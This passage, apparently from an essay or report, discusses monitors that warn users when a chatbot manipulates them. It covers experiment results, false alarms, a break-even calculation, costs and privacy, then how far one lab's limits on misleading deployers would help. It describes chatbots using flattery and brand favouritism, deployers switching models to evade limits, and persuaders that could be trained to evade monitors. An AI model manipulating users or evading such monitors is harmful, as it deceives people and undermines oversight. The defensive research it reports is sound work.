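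Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, built a monitor that did have to work from the text alone. It was a cartoon dog that barked when it detected flattery, favouritism towards a brand or another manipulative tactic. They tested it on 150 people in five groups of 30. People who received warnings they could dismiss followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for people without the dog. Half of the group without the dog chose a hotel that was both worse rated and more expensive than the alternative, compared with 13% of the group with dismissable warnings.

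Forcing people to write a reply to each warning seemed to help less, as did teaching them about the tactics beforehand, and neither was clearly different from no protection. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves, so a defence that relies on users noticing manipulation will miss most of it.

False alarms are the main drawback. In the group that could dismiss warnings, the dog caught nearly nine of the ten planned manipulations per person but also flagged about four other messages, so around a third of its warnings were false. Wachowiak and colleagues' warden sometimes led people to reject good advice. When the assistant was honest, people made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden than without.

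Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often people meet a manipulative assistant. If a proportion *p* of conversations are manipulative and a bad decision costs the same either way, the warden's benefits and costs balance when

35.0*p* = 8.6(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* ≈ 0.20. The warden would do more harm than good unless about one conversation in five was manipulative. If it were one in a hundred, being manipulated would have to cost about 24 times as much as wrongly rejecting good advice. That could be true of a fraudulent investment, but not of a choice between two hotels. The 8.6-point figure may overstate the harm, since people who refused the honest coding assistant usually offered it a sensible, narrower kind of access. Even so, it seems better to switch a warden on for money, medicine and passwords than to leave it running all day.

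Wardens are not very expensive to run. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations, in which a warden reduced the adversary's success from 34.7% to 12.3%. Simulated users followed the warnings more closely than real people did, so the cost is more informative than the effect. The simulations cost about $700, or four cents per conversation, including the models that played the adversary and the user. At that price, ten short conversations a day would cost about $13 a month, and the warden alone should cost less.

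It is less clear who would pay for a tool that warns users when an AI is steering them. A company that earns money from steering its users has no reason to supply one. Banks and employers have more reason to, because they can lose money when a customer or employee is deceived. Individuals could buy their own, but the people who need one most may be the least likely to. In the AI Watchdog experiment, people who trusted AI more followed more of the manipulative suggestions and reported noticing less manipulation.

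A monitor also has to read private conversations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore chose an open-weight model so that a later version could run on the user's own device, although their prototype ran on a server. Publishing a model's parameters thus helps people defend themselves, but it also helps propagandists. None of these monitors has been tested against a persuader trained to evade it, and if one became popular, someone would surely train a persuader to do so.

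### How much one lab's decision matters

Suppose a share *s* of all misleading conversations would take place on a lab's models, and a share *r* of those would move to another model if the lab adopted strict limits. Adopting the limits then prevents *s*(1 − *r*) of all misleading conversations. In the table below, the values of *s* for the labs' own chatbots are based on web visits in October, assuming that every chatbot would mislead people equally often without the limits. The other numbers are illustrative guesses.

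| Source of the misleading conversations | Lab's share (*s*) | Share that moves elsewhere (*r*) | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots' own answers, if OpenAI adopts limits | 56% | 5% | 53% |
| Chatbots' own answers, if Anthropic adopts limits | 12% | 5% | 11% |
| Ordinary businesses steering their customers | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Organised propagandists | 40% | 95% | 2% |

A lab's decision about the limits matters most in its own chatbot. Few users would look for a less truthful chatbot, though some might leave if theirs contradicted them too often. The Decoder reported early in 2026 that about 20% of ChatGPT's web users also used Gemini in the same week, so they already have an alternative.

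Deployers who want to mislead people can easily switch models. Costello and colleagues accessed all four of the newer models in their study through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many developers' models. A deployer whose instructions GPT-5.2 ignored could probably switch to one of the other three in minutes.

The effect of one lab's limits depends on whether other labs adopt them too. For example, three labs might each host a third of the misleading deployers, all of whom would switch labs to avoid limits, but half of whom would give up rather than run an open-weight model themselves. The first two labs to adopt limits would prevent nothing, because their deployers would move to a lab without them. Once the third lab adopted limits, half of all the misleading conversations would stop. Each lab could therefore truthfully argue that acting alone would make no difference to these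 deployers. This is a good argument for rules that bind all the labs at once, but it doesn't justify any one lab waiting for the others, since one of them has to go first.

Limits on deployers work only if nearly every lab takes part, but a single lab can give everyone a persuasive model by releasing its parameters. Another release adds little if people can already download equally persuasive models, as they can at the level of the 2024 GPT-4o. The decision to release matters much more when a lab's model is more persuasive than anything already available to download.
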